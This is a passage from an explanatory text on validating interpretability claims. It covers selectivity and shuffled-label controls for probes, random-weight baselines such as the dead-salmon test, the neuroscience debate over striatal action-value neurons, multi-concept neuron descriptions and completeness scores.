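Later researchers questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task falls substantially when the network is randomised. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful or that the network represents each word's identity clearly.

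Testing against fully random labels also can't show that a neuron responds to a correlated feature instead of the guessed one. The invented sports neuron scored 88.5% as an athlete neuron when a tenth of the negatives came from sports coverage. It would score about 50% on labels assigned by coin toss, and that gap would make it appear highly selective.

A better control keeps the link between the label and the suspected rival feature. Suppose we shuffle the "athlete" labels among the sports texts only. The labels now carry information about sport but none about athletes, and the neuron still scores 88.0%. This is only half a percentage point lower than with the real labels, so nearly all of the neuron's accuracy comes from sport.

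*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict success or failure from activations at various positions. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The study shuffled the labels within each position, which kept each position's success rate the same, and trained new probes on them. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position can't explain this advantage, but another property that differs between activations at the same position could.

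### Searching an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. The researcher repeats the search on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and calculates

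$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The study used 100 copies for each of three searches. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

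The third search, in the small language model Pythia 160M, was for the latitude and longitude of places. The random copies of the model kept its trained embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose to slightly above 45% after the trained layers. The trained layers therefore added some information about location, but most of it was already in the embeddings.

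Accuracy on the sentiment task is a poor way to find out what training has added to BERT. Random layers preserve a lot of information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" are often enough to classify it. The result therefore does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment.

A related warning is that sparse autoencoders get similar description scores on trained and random networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extends this finding to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

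Comparing what the units respond to before and after training can be more useful. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that simple properties such as colour predicted activity well in an untrained image network, whereas the pictures' labels were better predictors after training.

Even a clear difference between a trained network and an untrained one doesn't show that the researcher has named a neuron correctly. For example, training could produce a neuron that responds to sport, with nothing similar in a random network. A researcher who mistakenly called it an athlete neuron would still pass this test easily.

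### "Action-value neurons" in unrelated recordings

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for neurons in an animal's brain that represent the value of an action, which is the reward the animal expects from it. They record neurons while the animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change from time to time. They estimate both values on each trial from the animal's past choices and rewards, then test whether each neuron's firing is significantly related to exactly one of them. In several prominent studies, 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, passed this test.

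Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the test to neurons that could not have represented these values. They paired 89 neurons from the motor cortex of a monkey and 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with action values from a simulated experiment. The test identified 36% of the monkey's neurons and 23% of the rats' as action-value neurons, when just under 10% should have passed by chance.

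The error came from treating each trial as independent, a problem that recording more trials does not solve. Estimated values change slowly as an animal learns, and a neuron's firing rate can also drift slowly for unrelated reasons. Two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together by accident, and the test counts one long coincidence as many separate pieces of evidence.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own recording session and from other sessions. A genuine action-value neuron should match the values from its own session best. In earlier recordings from rats, the standard test had identified 32% of neurons as action-value neurons, but only 3.6% passed the new test.

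Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by analysing a larger set of recordings with several tests designed to allow for drift. They found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum. They also showed that tests that compare sessions can be too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules have similar action values. Drift had therefore inflated the earlier counts, but it probably doesn't explain all of them.

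*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* now uses simulated sessions to guard against such accidental correlations. Researchers who study language models may need a similar precaution when many examples come from the same document, because neighbouring passages share a topic and style. They can keep each document's examples together when they shuffle labels or divide the data.

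A second problem was that researchers could misidentify a real signal. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that never computed action values, with neurons that represented only the probability of choosing an action, known as the policy. The standard test classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

The policy rises with one action's value and falls with the other's, so a neuron that encodes the policy is related to both. But firing is noisy, so often only one of the two relationships reaches statistical significance. The researcher then wrongly takes the nonsignificant result as evidence that the neuron is unrelated to the other value.

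The solution was to look for a quantity related to action value but not to policy. If the two values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, vary by the same amount, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1 + Q_2,\; Q_1 - Q_2) = \mathrm{Var}(Q_1) - \mathrm{Var}(Q_2) = 0$$

A neuron that represents one action's value should follow both the sum and the difference of the two actions' values, while a policy neuron should follow only the difference. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein required both in a simulated experiment that also prevented drift from misleading the test. Only 5% of the policy neurons passed, compared with 32% of the true action-value neurons. The stricter test therefore rejects most policy neurons but also misses about two-thirds of the action-value neurons.

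### Predicting a neuron from many concepts

An ordinary search starts with one concept and looks for a neuron that predicts it. Oikarinen and Weng reverse this by starting with a neuron and looking for a combination of concepts that predicts its activation:

$$\hat{a}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in image $x$, taken from human labels or from a model that matches images with text. The method adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the prediction. For the neuron that responds to snow, the strongest terms were "snowmobile" (2.78), "ski" (2.60) and "sled" (1.97).

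Oikarinen and Weng tested these descriptions on new images. They used a second model to estimate which concepts were present, so that the first model's errors would not automatically produce a good score. They compared the predicted activations with the real ones, then ran the network with the predictions in place of the real activations. In the replacement test, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods, which usually give a neuron a single label.

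This approach can reveal that a neuron responds to several things, or that "sport" predicts its activations better than "athlete" does. But if nearly every sports picture in the collection shows an athlete, the two concepts predict almost the same activations, and the method may return either. The researcher still needs pictures that show one without the other.

Completeness scores apply a similar idea to the whole network, by measuring how much of its behaviour a set of concepts accounts for. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite one that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020. In simplified form, the researcher keeps only the activation's values along the concept directions, predicts the network's task from them, and calculates

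$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. If the network is right 90% of the time, the concepts alone give 80% and chance is 50%, the score is $30/40 = 0.75$. A quarter of the network's advantage over chance then depends on something the list of concepts leaves out.

A low score suggests that features are missing, but a high score is not evidence that the names are right. The calculation uses only the values along the directions, so renaming "sport" as "athletes" would not change the score. The score also becomes less informative as the list grows. In a layer with $d$ coordinates, almost any $d$ random directions preserve all the information in the activation, so they would score close to 1 without representing any recognisable concept.

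### Rivals that nobody has proposed

Even a narrow question can have infinitely many rival answers. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein note that a neuron might respond to $aQ_1 + bQ_2$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$. Action value, policy and the sum of the values are special cases, and a researcher would have to test every other combination separately. The neuron might also respond to the ratio of the two values, which can't be written in this form. They conclude that no analysis can exclude every alternative.

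More data does not help a researcher choose between two explanations if the experiment gives the same result under both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that makes two internal copies of its input, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who suspects that A carries the signal can set B to zero and see that the network still works perfectly. This seems to confirm the guess, but the network would work equally well with A set to zero instead, which would support B. Setting B to 1 when the input is 0 would change the output and show that B matters too, but a researcher who had not considered that B might carry the signal would have no reason to try it.
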